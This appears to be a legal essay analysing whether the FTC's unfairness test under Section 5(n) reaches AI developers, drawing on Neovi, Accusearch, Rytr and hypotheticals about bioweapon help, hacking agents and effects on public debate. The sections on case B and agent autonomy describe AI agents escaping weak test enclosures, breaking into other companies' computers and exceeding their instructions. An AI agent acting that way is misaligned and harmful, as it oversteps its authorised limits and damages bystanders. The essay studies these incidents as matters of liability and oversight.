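Most unfairness cases are about money. The FTC's 1980 Policy Statement gives the example of Holland Furnace, whose servicemen took apart people's furnaces and refused to reassemble them until the owners agreed to buy services or parts. Lost time can also count. Beales describes a case against John Zuccarini, who registered some 6,000 misspelled versions of popular web addresses and trapped visitors in advertising windows that multiplied as they tried to close them. Getting out could take twenty minutes, and people who switched off their computers instead lost their unsaved work.

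Dangers to health and safety also count, so cases A and B easily meet this part of the test. A biological attack kills people, the break-ins cost companies money, and shutting down a hospital would physically harm its patients.

The Commission was much more reluctant to count "emotional impact and other more subjective types of harm," which it said would not ordinarily make a practice unfair. In a footnote, it allowed that emotional effects "might possibly" count in an extreme case if there was also clear proof of tangible injury, and it cited for comparison the federal law against harassing late-night calls by debt collectors. Under this rule, the FTC ordinarily could not establish injury in case A just by showing that the threat of an attack already frightens the public.

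Whether an invasion of privacy alone counts as a substantial injury is unsettled. The three Eleventh Circuit judges who suspended the LabMD order doubted that the statute covers intangible harm such as the exposure of medical tests. But the judge in Kochava's case accepted that a serious enough invasion of privacy could be a substantial injury in itself.

The case for counting political harm is even weaker. Suppose a chatbot sends voters to the wrong polling place. The wasted bus fare is a kind of loss the FTC routinely handles, though a trivial one. The lost vote matters far more, but it is neither a financial nor a health injury, and nothing in the Policy Statement clearly covers it.

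### How much harm is enough

According to Beales, an injury can be substantial because it does a little harm to many people or serious harm to each person it affects. Orkin's fee increase, for example, did a little harm to many people, while International Harvester's tractors burned or killed a few.

Beales adds that the total injury need not be large if the practice has no offsetting benefits. His example is Certified Merchant Services, which charged small businesses undisclosed fees for processing credit cards. Each business lost between tens and hundreds of dollars, and the FTC considered the aggregate harm sufficient. By that standard, the repair bills in case B are probably large enough. The deaths in case A are plainly large enough, whether a court counts the 10,000 people an attack would kill or the expected 10 deaths a year.

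The Policy Statement also excludes "merely speculative" harm. A harm can be speculative because it may never happen, or because people disagree about whether it is an injury at all. Beales is concerned with the second sense when he writes that the FTC should not second-guess markets when "the existence of consumer injury is itself disputed." Case C is speculative in that sense, while Case A is speculative only in the first, since nobody disputes that killing people injures them.

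### Discriminatory AI and the argument for a broader reading

The fullest argument for a broad view of injury comes from the debate over discriminatory AI. Selbst and his co-author, Solon Barocas, begin with biased systems for hiring and lending, where they think the FTC could easily show substantial injury. They then turn to voice recognition that works badly for certain communities. Customers in those communities do not get everything they paid for, have to deal with the errors, and may suffer an affront to their dignity. Selbst and Barocas argue that although each loss is small, the FTC can treat the total as substantial if "large swaths of the population" suffer it.

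According to The Regulatory Review's *How the FTC Could Regulate Algorithmic Discrimination* (2024), they would count not only losses to individuals but also harm to the "social standing of a group of consumers overall," so a product could cause substantial injury by offending the dignity of a whole group. They also note that private plaintiffs in federal court must allege "concrete" and "particularized" harm, while the FTC needs only likely injury. The FTC can therefore sue where a private plaintiff could not, but it must still prove an injury that Section 5(n) recognizes.

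The FTC first brought a claim of this type in October 2022, against a group of car dealerships called Passport. It alleged that Black customers had paid on average $291 more in interest than similar white customers, and Latino customers $235 more. Commissioner Noah Phillips dissented from that part of the complaint. In *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Noah Joshua Phillips*, Phillips (2022) objected that Section 5 names no protected groups and no sectors of the economy, so on the majority's theory the FTC could sue a music service for recommending more male artists than female ones. He did not deny that paying an extra $291 is an injury. Supporters of the theory hoped to fill gaps in civil rights law, but Phillips answered that the gaps were "lines drawn by the legislature."

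By August 2026 this had become the agency's official position. Andrew Ferguson, who had dissented from a similar claim in 2024, was now chairman. In its *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and “Unfair Discrimination” Claims*, the Commission gave up all discrimination claims under Section 5. It argued that Congress uses the word "discriminate" when it means to ban discrimination, and that courts want clear authorization before they let an agency claim a sweeping new power. It also relied on a 2023 decision in which a federal district court in Texas rejected the same theory, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had tried under nearly identical statutory language.

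The Commission quoted the Texas court's remark that "we typically think of discrimination as a separate problem from consumer protection." The same words appear in the introduction to Selbst and Barocas's article, where they go on to argue that the two problems merge when a large industry sells products that discriminate. The Texas decision is also weaker support than the Commission made it sound, since elsewhere in the same document the Commission dismissed district court rulings it disagreed with on the ground that they bind only the parties.

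The reply is a stronger objection to turning Section 5 into a general civil rights law than to Selbst and Barocas's account of injury. In Passport's case, the injury was financial, because buyers paid extra interest. The Commission's new position does not prevent it from adding up small financial losses, and the policy does not bind future commissioners. The idea that harm to a group's social standing counts as injury is much more vulnerable, because it fits badly with the 1980 rule on subjective harm and the FTC abandoned its discrimination claims before any court had ruled on them.

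### Why case C fails even if its effects are real

Even if researchers proved that the model in case C had made public argument more uniform and spread errors further, the FTC still could not act, because nobody has lost money, health, time or privacy.

The rule about small harms to many people does not solve this problem, because it depends on adding up individual losses. Selbst and Barocas support the rule with a passage by the legal scholar Dennis Hirsch, who writes that the FTC may add together "discrete injuries to particular individuals." Orkin's small fee increases added up to a large sum, but case C has no individual losses to add. The quality of public debate belongs to everyone jointly, and no one can say what a single person's share of it was worth before the model appeared. Even the idea of injury to a group's social standing does not fit, since it concerns products that treat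 one group worse than others, and the model in case C affects everyone alike.

The FTC could look for ordinary injuries within the model's general effect on public debate. If the model repeated a false tax deadline and a million people each paid a $20 penalty, the total loss would be $20 million, and an unfairness case might succeed. But the case would concern only the false deadline, so winning it would not improve public debate.

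Public policy would not help much either. In the 1980 Statement, the FTC cited First Amendment decisions as evidence that restrictions on advertising harm consumers by keeping information from them. A developer would argue that the same decisions protect what its model tells people.

When the FTC addressed the slant of AI answers in a policy statement it proposed in July 2026, it relied on deception instead. The agency said that companies were likely to deceive users if they steered a system's answers toward objectives the users would not expect. Nine civil rights groups opposed the proposal in a joint comment, *AI Policy Statement, Matter No. P264200* (Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, 2026). They objected that the agency had not cited a single consumer deceived because a developer was trying to comply with state AI rules or civil rights protections, and that it had given no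 clear standard for an "unexpected objective." Even if the FTC is right, its deception theory cannot reach case C, where the developer has told the truth and many of the people affected have never used the model.

### Whether "consumers" means buyers

The narrow reading of "consumers," which covers only people who buy or use the company's own product, has a respectable basis in the text. Section 5 refers elsewhere to "persons" and to the interest of "the public," which suggests that Congress meant a smaller group when it wrote "consumers." The rest of the test also seems written for buyers, since it concerns whether consumers could have avoided the injury and whether the practice benefits them. In the 1980 Statement, the Commission described consumers as people making "their own private purchasing decisions" and said that most of its cases concerned sellers' behavior.

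History also gives the narrow reading some support, especially for excluding businesses. The 1964 criteria covered injury to "consumers (or competitors or other businessmen)," but in 1994 Congress kept only "consumers." Senator Burton Wheeler, a sponsor of the 1938 amendment, said that it would make the injured consumer "of equal concern before the law with the merchant," so he evidently thought of consumers and merchants as different people.

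But the statute does not say "customers" or "purchasers." The narrow reading has to add the words "of the company's product" after "consumers," and everyone is a consumer of something. The FTC has also long acted for people who bought nothing from the company it accused. The children in the Philip Morris case had not bought the razor blades, and Kochava could sell phone owners' locations without their ever dealing with it. The victims in *Neovi*, the Ninth Circuit's case on fraudulent checks, were not customers of the company the FTC sued either.

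The clearest example is the FTC's complaint against Brian Westby, who sent spam advertising a pornographic website and put other people's addresses in the "from" line. Thousands of undeliverable messages bounced back to the owners of those addresses, who also received angry replies from people who thought the owners had sent the spam. As Beales points out, a deception claim could not help the owners, because they had not relied on anything Westby said. The FTC therefore alleged unfairness. It counted damage to the owners' computer systems, time spent deleting messages and harm to their reputations. It also treated the owners as consumers, although they were bystanders.

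Beales also calls the victims of Certified Merchant Services "small business consumers." They were customers of the company, however, while the hacked companies in case B are both businesses and bystanders. The FTC would have to combine this example with Westby's to cover the hacked companies. Both examples come from the agency's own complaints, as described by the official in charge of its consumer work, so they are good evidence of how the FTC has used the word "consumer" but much weaker evidence of what a court would accept. A large corporation with its own security staff would also look less like a consumer than a shopkeeper who paid a hidden fee would. The FTC's safer course in case B would be to look for individuals harmed through the companies, such as customers who lost access to their accounts.

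A court looking for a compromise might count anyone hurt while using an ordinary product or service, whoever sold it. The owners of the email addresses would qualify, and so would patients in a hospital that AI agents had shut down. But the results would be absurd in case A. If an attacker released a pathogen in a subway station, the court would count the people injured on the trains but not those injured on the street above.

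Even the narrow reading would not exclude every victim in case A. If three in ten people used the developer's model and the attack struck at random, about 3,000 of the 10,000 dead would be users. The expected toll among users alone would be 0.001 × 3,000, or 3 deaths a year, which is still substantial. The developer could reply that the attack would have killed these people whether or not they used the model, so they did not die *as* users. That argument requires a further restriction that is not in the statute either.

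The best argument against counting everyone is that it would turn any harm to the public into a consumer protection matter. Pertschuk's suggestion that the FTC might pursue polluters is an example, and Congress reacted badly to it. But the other elements would still limit the agency, and it is hard to defend a reading that protects the owner of an email account from spam but not a passerby from a fatal disease. A court would probably count the individual victims in case A as consumers, though none of the examples above involves nearly as many bystanders.

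### The aerosol petition

A court could accept all of this and still think that another agency should deal with the danger. The FTC once reached that conclusion when it turned down the petition on aerosol propellants because other bodies were already studying fluorocarbons. The 1980 Statement cites the refusal letter, which the FTC's acting secretary, John Dugan, sent to Action on Smoking and Health, an anti-smoking group, in January 1977.

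The Commission did not say which danger the petition was about, but scientists had been warning since 1974 that fluorocarbons were damaging the ozone layer. Like the dangers people fear from AI, this one threatened people who had never bought a spray can as much as those who used one every day. The FTC rejected the petition even though it asked only for disclosure, a mild remedy well within the agency's usual work.

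However, the refusal is a precedent about the Commission's discretion, not about the limits of the statute. The Commission did not say that the harm was of the wrong kind or that the victims were not consumers. It was explaining when it would act on public policy alone, which Congress no longer allows it to do. It also relied on the work of other bodies, and in 1978 federal agencies banned most aerosol uses of these chemicals. The comparison would help an AI developer most if the developer could name a better-qualified agency that was dealing with the risk, but no federal agency licenses AI models before release. Even so, a judge who doubted that the FTC knows much about pathogens could cite the refusal as evidence that the agency once had similar doubts about its own expertise.

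### What a ban on biological weapons can prove

The FTC can cite a public policy as evidence only if the policy is "established." Under the FTC's 1980 Statement, the policy must come from a formal source, such as a statute, a judicial decision or the Constitution, and it must be widely shared, not "the isolated decision of a single state or a single court." A general sense that AI is dangerous would not qualify, and neither would a single state's AI law. Some state AI laws have also been short-lived. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law notes that Colorado repealed much of its AI Act before the act took effect.

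The policy against biological weapons passes the test easily. The United States has joined a treaty that bans them, and Congress has made it a crime to develop or possess a biological agent for use as a weapon. Both apply before anyone is hurt, which is evidence that Congress considers the danger serious enough to act on early. In case B, the FTC could similarly cite the federal law against breaking into computers.

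The FTC is free to cite such a policy, and it may also need one. In its 2018 LabMD decision, the Eleventh Circuit wrote that an unfair practice must cause the injury that Section 5(n) describes and also offend a well-established standard grounded in statute, the common law or the Constitution.

A developer could use Phillips's argument about lines drawn by the legislature to cite the weapons law in its own defense. The law punishes people who make such weapons or *knowingly* help certain others get them. A company that releases a model with weak safeguards does neither, so it might argue that Congress chose to leave such companies alone. This argument is not very convincing, because Congress passed the law in 1990, long before anyone had to decide how to treat AI models that can explain virology. But the argument does show that the policy condemns the attack much more clearly than it condemns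 releasing the model.

The Commission wrote in 1980 that public policy becomes more important "whenever objective evidence of consumer injury is difficult to obtain," which describes case A. But the weaker the FTC's other evidence is, the more its case depends on policy, and the closer it comes to making policy its primary basis, which the statute forbids.

The policy also helps least with the weakest part of case A, the probability of the attack. The FTC hardly needs help to show that mass death by disease is a covered kind of injury or that 10,000 deaths are substantial. But it lacks a probability high enough to call the attack "likely," and a ban on biological weapons is not evidence of how often an AI model will help someone build one. A judge who applied the strict or the middle reading of "likely" would have to dismiss case A even after agreeing with the FTC about the kind of harm,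 its size and its victims.

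## Who causes the injury when a user or the AI itself does the damage

In case A, a stranger questions the developer's model, buys equipment, grows a pathogen and releases it, a grave crime that kills people. Under Section 5(n), the FTC must show that the company's *practice* "causes or is likely to cause" the injury, and the developer will argue that the attacker caused it.

One common test of causation is whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's conduct. Case A passes this test by design, since the attack would not have happened if the developer had not released the model. But the test is too broad to use alone. The attacker may also have needed a refrigerator, and few people would think the FTC should sue the company that sold it. The statute provides no way to distinguish the developer from the refrigerator seller, so the FTC has to rely on older court decisions.

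### Qchex and the fraudulent checks

The leading decision, *FTC v. Neovi, Inc* (McKeown, 2010), concerns Qchex, a website that let registered users create checks and send them by post or email from 2000 to 2006. Users opened an account by entering a name, an email address and bank account details. For most of that time Qchex did not verify that the bank account belonged to the user, and fraudsters entered other people's details and drew on their money. Over six years, Qchex froze more than 13,750 accounts for fraud. Those accounts had produced nearly 155,000 checks worth more than $402,750,000, over half the value of all checks drawn through the site. The victims included Goldman Sachs, the University of Chicago and the FTC itself.

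Qchex argued that it could not have caused the fraud because only users could create checks, using its software. Judge Margaret McKeown, writing for the Ninth Circuit, replied that by this reasoning a publishing house does not create books, because it needs authors. The users also needed Qchex to make the checks, so its argument would imply that nobody made them.

She held that companies can injure consumers through practices that "facilitate, or contribute to, ill intentioned schemes if the injury was a predictable consequence." The FTC did not have to prove that Qchex actually knew of the harm. The harm was easy to predict because Qchex had received hundreds of letters and thousands of phone calls about unauthorized withdrawals, and its president testified that the company had expected fraudulent use from the beginning.

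McKeown held Qchex liable for harm it caused "through its own deeds," creating and delivering unverified checks, and not for aiding and abetting the fraudsters. She took no position on whether Section 5 covers aiding and abetting. In case A, then, the FTC should describe the harmful practice as something the developer itself does, such as generating detailed help with weapons for anyone who asks.

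That description fits well if the model runs on the developer's own computers. The user types a question and the developer's computers generate the answer, much as workers at a company linked to Qchex printed and mailed the checks. It fits less well if the developer publishes the model's weights, the files that let other people run the model. The user's computer then generates the answer, and the developer looks more like a firm that sells check-printing machines. McKeown's reasoning may still cover such a firm, since she wrote that Qchex brought the checks into being "or provided the means to do so," but she did not have to decide a case in which the company had only provided the means.

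The Ninth Circuit soon applied *Neovi* to Wells, whose company, InterBill, had carried out unauthorized transactions. Wells had not made reasonable inquiries or reacted when he received materials that did not match the program he thought he was serving. The Ninth Circuit (2010) treated the transactions as an unfair practice and upheld an order to repay everything consumers had lost. In that court, carelessness about what other people are doing can therefore be enough for liability.

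*Neovi* also weakens AI developers' common argument that a would-be attacker could get the same help from a rival model. Qchex had argued that its victims' bank details were already in criminal hands, so someone would have harmed them anyway. McKeown held that if Qchex "caused or helped to cause" the injury, it was no defense that someone else would have done so. A developer has a better argument if its model gave the attacker only information he already knew from a textbook, because the model then provided no weapons uplift and did not help to cause the injury.

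The obvious difference between Qchex and case A is that misuse was far more common in Qchex. More than half the money that passed through Qchex came from accounts the company later froze for fraud. In one of the earlier decisions McKeown relied on, a company kept bank accounts for a telemarketing scheme in which 40 percent of the withdrawals were returned as unauthorized. A general-purpose model might have a hundred million users, of whom perhaps a handful want to build a weapon.

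### Accusearch and the telephone records

From February 2003 to January 2006, Accusearch ran a website, Abika.com, that advertised the records of anyone's telephone calls. A customer paid the company a fee, Accusearch passed the request to an outside researcher, and the researcher sent back a list of the calls (Hartz 2009, *Federal Trade Commission v. Accusearch Inc*). With a few exceptions, federal law forbids telephone companies to disclose such records without their customers' consent, so the researchers almost inevitably had to use fraud or theft. The FTC said that some of the people whose records Accusearch sold had been stalked or harassed, and that many had paid to change telephone providers.

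Accusearch said it had trusted its researchers to obey the law. The trial judge called this "claim of blissful ignorance" implausible, because the company's emails showed that the researchers were using underhanded means. He ordered Accusearch to give up $199,692.71 in profits.

At least two other wrongdoers stood between Accusearch and a victim of stalking: the researcher who tricked the telephone company and the customer who misused the list. The trial judge still found that Accusearch had caused the researchers' fraud each time it placed an order. The appellate decision is weaker authority on causation than people sometimes assume, because Accusearch did not contest the elements of unfairness on appeal.

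Accusearch argued that the law on telephone records applied only to telephone companies, so it had broken no law. Judge Harris Hartz, writing for the Tenth Circuit, replied that a practice can be unfair even if no other statute forbids it, and that what mattered was whether *somebody* had violated the telephone law. On that reasoning, the FTC could cite the law against biological weapons in case A even though the developer had not broken it, because the attacker's violation would be enough. The FTC would not need authority to enforce that law.

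Developers will prefer another passage, in which Hartz wrote that we would not ordinarily call the builder of a highway "responsible" for its use by a fleeing bank robber. He was explaining why a neutral service keeps its protection under Section 230, a separate law that shields internet services from liability for material other people supply. The remark therefore does not limit Section 5(n), though many judges share the intuition behind it. It could not help Accusearch, because the company had asked for the confidential records and paid people to get them.

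### Apps that track someone else's phone

The FTC has also acted against companies that sold apps for secretly monitoring another person's phone. In 2019 it settled with Retina-X, which marketed its apps for monitoring children and employees. In 2021 it settled with the maker of SpyFone and banned the company from the surveillance business. The buyers did the spying, but the unfair practice, in the FTC's view, was selling the apps without taking reasonable steps to ensure that buyers had a lawful purpose.

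These cases are closer to case A than Qchex is, because the FTC based its claim on a missing safeguard and did not need to show what share of buyers were stalkers. But the apps ran hidden from the person whose phone they monitored, which is far more useful to a stalker than to an employer who has told his staff about the monitoring. Both companies settled, so no court tested the theory.

### Supplying the means of wrongdoing

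The FTC has an older theory, called "means and instrumentalities," for companies whose products other people misuse. *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2024) traces it to a 1922 Supreme Court case about Winsted Hosiery, a clothing maker that falsely labeled its goods as wool. The shops that bought the clothes knew the labels were false, so the company argued that it had deceived nobody. The Court held that the company was still a wrongdoer because it had given the shops the means to defraud their customers.

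The FTC later used the theory against firms that made punch boards for illegal lotteries, since the boards had no other real purpose. It also used the theory against people at the top of pyramid schemes who wrote false sales material for others to repeat. Ferguson argued that when a product also has lawful uses, its supplier is liable only if it "knows, or has reason to know" that the recipient will use the product to violate Section 5. His main example was Waltham Watch, a clockmaker that licensed its famous name to another firm, learned that the firm was using the name to fool buyers, and did nothing.

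Ferguson admitted that the theory becomes "less coherent the closer one looks." The FTC has sometimes described it as a way to hold a company directly liable and sometimes as a substitute for aiding and abetting.

The theory fits case A badly because it applies when the recipient himself breaks Section 5, by deceiving customers or treating them unfairly in commerce. A swindler who uses a chatbot to write false advertisements does that, but a terrorist who releases a pathogen is committing mass murder, which it would be strange to call an unfair trade practice. For case A, the FTC would do better to rely on *Neovi* and argue that the developer's own practice causes the injury.

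### The Rytr case and its reversal

In September 2024 the FTC applied both approaches to an AI product. Rytr sold a writing assistant with 43 functions for drafting text such as emails, song lyrics and job descriptions, and one of them wrote product reviews. A user entered a few keywords and chose a tone, and for $29 a month could generate unlimited reviews. The FTC alleged that the tool invented specific details the user had never supplied, so almost any review published as written would be false.

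According to the FTC's complaint, 24 subscribers had each generated over 10,000 reviews, 114 over 1,000 and 630 over 100. The FTC charged that Rytr had supplied its subscribers with the means to deceive and that offering the service was itself unfair. Rytr settled. The consent order, which the Commission made final in December 2024, banned Rytr from selling any service "dedicated to or advertised, promoted, or offered as" generating reviews or testimonials.

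The Commission had not identified any published false review. *Amidst AI Crackdown Hype, FTC Stakes Out Aggressive New Position*, a law firm's commentary, argues that the new element in the case was the attempt to hold a company directly liable for potential misuse, rather than AI.

Ferguson, then a commissioner in the minority, objected that the same theory would condemn the makers of pencils, typewriters and smartphones, since somebody could use any of them to write a false review. He compared Rytr's tool to the Betamax video recorder. The Supreme Court held in 1984 that selling the recorder did not infringe copyright, because people could also use it lawfully. He also argued that punishing a company for a tool that helps people write threatens free speech. He mentioned "doomsayers" who fear for the survival of civilization, and concluded that the public's limited understanding of AI was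 a reason not to regulate it yet, but "to stay our hand."

His colleague Melissa Holyoak addressed the unfairness charge in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* (2024). She wrote that unfairness "requires proof—not speculation—of harm," and that the FTC had assumed users posted the drafts unchanged. She pointed out that Rytr offered up to three versions at a time, which makes little sense if nobody would read them. She also thought the majority had ignored the tool's benefits. For example, someone reviewing a dog shampoo might see a line about shedding in the draft, remember that his dog had been shedding more, and write a more useful review.

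By December 2025 Ferguson was chairman, and he and the only other commissioner, Mark Meador, voted to set the order aside. In an AI plan published that July, the White House had told the FTC to review its past orders for undue burdens on innovation. The Commission also gave a legal reason in its *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, saying that the complaint had never described a violation of Section 5.

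On the charge of supplying the means to deceive, the Commission found that Rytr had not written any deceptive marketing material itself and that its tool had honest uses. It also found that the complaint did not allege that Rytr knew or had reason to know of any unlawful use. On the unfairness charge, it found no facts showing that the tool had caused injury or was likely to, and found that the FTC had no evidence for its claim that the tool had little or no legitimate use. The Commission wrote that consumers benefit from new tools "even though almost all tools have both legal and illegal uses."

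The finding about knowledge is the least convincing part. Even if every request produced three versions, a subscriber with 10,000 reviews had made more than 3,300 separate requests, and no honest customer would review that many purchases. Rytr's own records gave it some reason to suspect what those 24 subscribers were doing. The Commission was more convincing about injury, because a false review harms nobody while it stays unread in an account, and it should not have been difficult to find at least a few that people had posted.

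### What Rytr means for a general-purpose model

Parker Poe's *FTC Reopens and Vacates Prior Order Against AI Writing Tool Provider* (2025) reads the reversal as an attempt to rule out cases that rest mainly on "speculative downstream misuse." Case A looks like such a case, and the developer has a stronger claim to legitimate uses than Rytr had. Almost everyone who uses a general-purpose model wants help with something harmless, so the FTC could not plausibly say the model exists to build weapons.

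However, the reversal does not bind any court. Rytr agreed to it, so nobody argued the other side. A later Commission could return to the 2024 position, but that position has no more judicial support, because it also came from a settlement. Neither the Commission in its order nor the two dissenters cited *Neovi*, the decision a federal judge in San Francisco would have to follow.

*Neovi* is hard to reconcile with the broadest version of the argument about tools. Qchex also had lawful uses, and nearly half the money that passed through it came from accounts the company never froze, but the company still lost. Copyright law may excuse a company automatically because its product has lawful uses, but Section 5(n) treats those uses as benefits that the FTC must weigh against the injury. The comparison with pencils is also weaker for an AI service, because a developer that runs its own model can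 read the requests, refuse them and close the account, while a pencil maker never learns what a customer writes.

The two positions are closer on knowledge. McKeown did not require actual knowledge, and the Commission accepted in the Rytr order that having "reason to know" is enough. It remains unclear whether the developer must have reason to suspect a particular user. Waltham Watch knew which firm was cheating, while Qchex knew only that a large part of its business was fraudulent, which was enough. The developer in case A can predict only that someone may someday use the model to build a weapon, so it knows less than either company did.

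The developer's position changes if its monitoring flags an account whose owner keeps asking how to make a pathogen spread more easily. If the developer continues to serve that account, it resembles Waltham Watch, except that the user is not breaking Section 5. The "reason to know" standard is meant to prevent developers from avoiding such knowledge by not monitoring, and McKeown refused to protect a company that had "turned a blind eye." Even so, a developer that monitors carefully creates more evidence against itself than one that does not.

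### When nobody has told the AI to do harm

In case B, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the developer has no criminal user to blame. It could try to blame the agents instead, arguing that it gave them a harmless task and they chose a harmful way to do it.

Ferguson said at a Reuters event in September 2026 that he avoided "anthropomorphizing" AI systems, which he regards as tools, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms*. If someone tells a tool to do something and it does it, he said, nobody asks "what do we do about the tool?" The newspaper took his remarks to suggest that AI companies should be liable for the harm their products cause.

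This view makes the developer's responsibility easier to establish in case B. If the agents are tools, the developer both made them and was using them, and no one else's choice comes between its conduct and the damage. The developer cannot blame the agents, just as a building firm cannot blame its crane for falling on a neighbor's house. The argument that protected Rytr does not apply either, because it concerns customers who misuse a tool, and case B has no customer.

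Treating the agents as independent actors would not help the developer much. Their decision to break in would then be like the fraudsters' decisions in *Neovi*, and the developer would still be liable if the break-in was a predictable consequence of how it ran the test.

The remark is less useful when a customer is running the agent. Suppose a shopkeeper asks an agent to look for security holes in his own website, and it breaks into his supplier's computers. In Ferguson's example, the tool does what someone told it to do, but the shopkeeper didn't tell the agent to break into anyone else's computers. *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026) describes several recent incidents in which AI systems went beyond their instructions in this way. The case resembles a car's brakes failing, which people usually blame on the manufacturer unless the driver had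 ignored a warning. If the shopkeeper had told the agent to get the job done by any means, he would share the blame. McKeown noted that a single violation can have more than one perpetrator.

Calling the agent a tool does not show that its behavior was predictable, and may make that harder to show, because ordinary tools do not find their own way around obstacles. To prove that the developer should have expected an escape, the FTC would need evidence of what agents tend to do when something blocks their task. Its witnesses would probably have to describe the agents as pursuing goals and choosing methods, and the developer's lawyers could then quote the chairman's warning against anthropomorphizing. The FTC could reply that a thermostat also responds to its surroundings without being a person, and that a developer who has reason to know about a machine's tendencies is responsible for them.

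The FTC must also identify a practice. A single unexpected escape looks like an accident, but continuing to test agents in a weak enclosure after an escape is clearly a practice. Because several developers have reported escapes, even a developer whose own agents have never escaped would find it hard to claim surprise.

### Foreseeability, safeguards and the number of steps

The number of steps before the injury matters least among the things that might separate the AI developer from the refrigerator seller. Accusearch's stalking victims were further removed from the company than Qchex's victims were, and Accusearch lost too. More steps do make the injury less likely. Suppose that in any given year there is a 1 in 10 chance that someone gets usable weapons advice from the model, a 1 in 10 chance that he then manages to make the pathogen, and a 1 in 10 chance that he releases it effectively.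 Multiplying the three gives the 1 in 1,000 chance in case A. That estimate already accounts for the length of the chain, so a court that also treated the length as a reason to deny causation would discount the risk twice.

A missing safeguard matters more, because it lets the FTC base its complaint on the company's own conduct rather than the user's crime. Qchex's offense was delivering checks it hadn't verified. Hackers did the damage in the Wyndham case, but the FTC's claim was about the hotel company's poor security. The missing safeguard must be one that would have reduced the risk, however. If better refusals and monitoring would have cut the risk in case A from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 5,000, the weak safeguards account for 0.0008 × 10,000, or 8 of the 10 expected deaths a year. If a determined attacker could have got around the better safeguards just as easily, the weak ones account for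 none of the expected deaths, and the FTC would have to argue that releasing the model at all was unfair.

Foreseeability matters most, but *Neovi* leaves its meaning unclear. A "predictable consequence" could be a kind of harm that a sensible company would anticipate, or a harm that the company should expect to happen. A developer that has tested its model and found that it helps with pathogens can predict the kind of harm in case A, but would not expect an attack in any given year or even decade. Qchex's injuries were predictable in both senses, so McKeown did not have to choose between them.

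The better reading is that causation concerns the kind of harm. Section 5(n) already deals with probability through the word "likely," so there is little reason for causation to test it again. On that reading, the FTC could establish causation in case A, at least for a model that runs on the developer's own computers, but the case would still depend on how improbable an injury can be and still fall under the statute. A judge who sympathized with the Rytr reversal would probably disagree, on the ground that a company does not cause a crime that almost none of its customers will commit.

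She would have no such difficulty with the break-ins in case B, where the developer's own agents did the damage. The developer's remaining argument would be that the other companies had left their systems badly protected. That might show they contributed to their losses, but the developer could not escape liability by pointing to other contributors any more than Qchex could. Whether those companies could reasonably have protected themselves is a separate element of the test.

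## Whether people could have avoided the injury

Section 5(n) covers only injury that is "not reasonably avoidable by consumers themselves." A diner could not reasonably avoid biting on a piece of glass in his soup, but he could avoid the discomfort of eating the hottest curry on the menu by ordering something else.

This element keeps the FTC from overruling people's choices. In its 1980 Policy Statement, the FTC wrote that it normally expects the market to correct itself, because people compare their options and avoid unsatisfactory ones. It steps in when a seller unreasonably creates or takes advantage of an obstacle to those choices. Beales gives the example of fast food and fast cars, which informed buyers choose even though somebody could argue that both do more harm than good. He thinks unwise choices call for consumer education rather than lawsuits.

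An injury also counts as avoidable only if people could reasonably have avoided it. The Commission noted in the Statement that people could in some sense avoid any injury by hiring experts to test every product, or by suing afterwards, but that either may be too expensive for individuals.

### What counts as a real chance to avoid harm

People can avoid an injury before it happens or limit it afterwards. In *Orkin Exterminating Company Inc v. Federal Trade Commission*, a case about termite contracts, Clark (1988) upheld the Commission's finding that Orkin's customers could do neither.

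The customers could have avoided the injury beforehand only if they had a reason to expect higher fees and a way to escape them. They had no reason to expect an increase, because their contracts allowed one only if the owner altered the building. Under the new schedule, a $15 annual fee rose to $25.

Orkin argued that customers could still complain or switch to a competitor. It restored the old fee for about 21,500 customers, roughly a tenth of those it had notified, but it told people about this option only if they complained. Some competitors said they would match the old price, but Orkin had no evidence that any would promise to keep it fixed. An option like these therefore makes an injury avoidable only if people know about it and it gives them back what they lost.

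The FTC's 1984 rule on consumer loans raised a harder question, because the borrowers had signed the terms that later hurt them. The rule banned terms that let a lender seize a borrower's household goods and terms that let it collect wages from the borrower's employer without going to court. A lenders' association challenged the ban, but the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld it in *American Financial Services v. FTC* (1985).

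The court agreed with the FTC that borrowers could not shop around for better terms. Similar lenders in the same area often used nearly identical forms, and lenders became wary of borrowers who asked what would happen if they defaulted. Most defaults followed events such as a lost job or a divorce. Because borrowers did not expect to default, they "quite reasonably" concentrated on interest rates and payments. Lenders had little reason to compete by offering gentler terms, since advertising them would attract the people most likely to default.

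Both rulings came before the 1994 amendment and gave the Commission's judgment more weight than a court would today. But Congress wrote nearly the same test into the statute, so a judge would probably still start from these rulings. The lending case matters for AI because it means a person who ignores a remote risk has not necessarily accepted it.

People can also know a precaution without knowing why it matters. International Harvester's manuals for newer tractors warned farmers not to open the fuel cap while the engine was hot, but did not mention that burning-hot gasoline might shoot out. The Commission concluded in 1984 that this warning did not make the injuries avoidable. The company's engineers had themselves often taken the caps off during tests.

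### From bystanders to corporate customers

The victims in case A do not know that an attack is coming, which model helped the attacker, or who released that model. They could not reasonably be expected to avoid trains, crowds and eventually all other people. Medical treatment might save some of them, and the families of the dead could sue, but a lawsuit would not undo the deaths.

The developer might argue that users who died could have canceled their accounts, but canceling would not have protected them, because the pathogen would reach people with or without accounts. Likewise, in case C, a person who stops using the model still lives with its effect on public debate, so the FTC would probably satisfy this element, even though it would lose on injury.

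The businesses in case B are better able to protect themselves than the farmers, because they already know that hackers exist and so have a reason to take the usual precautions. If the agents got in through a flaw that a free update had fixed six months earlier, the developer could fairly argue that the business should have installed the update. It could not argue this if the agents had found a flaw that nobody knew about. A judge would also expect more of a bank with 200 security staff than of a florist, since the Commission's point about expense concerned individual consumers.

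Businesses can limit the damage only if they know about the break-in. If a developer offered to pay for repairs but told only the companies that complained, its offer would have the same weakness as Orkin's.

A business's customers may have had no way to prevent a break-in, even if the business could have. A hospital patient, for example, can't inspect the hospital's software before an operation. Because the test is whether the injury was avoidable "by consumers themselves," the developer would struggle to argue that the hospital's carelessness made the patient's injury avoidable. This is another reason for the FTC to look for injured individuals in case B.

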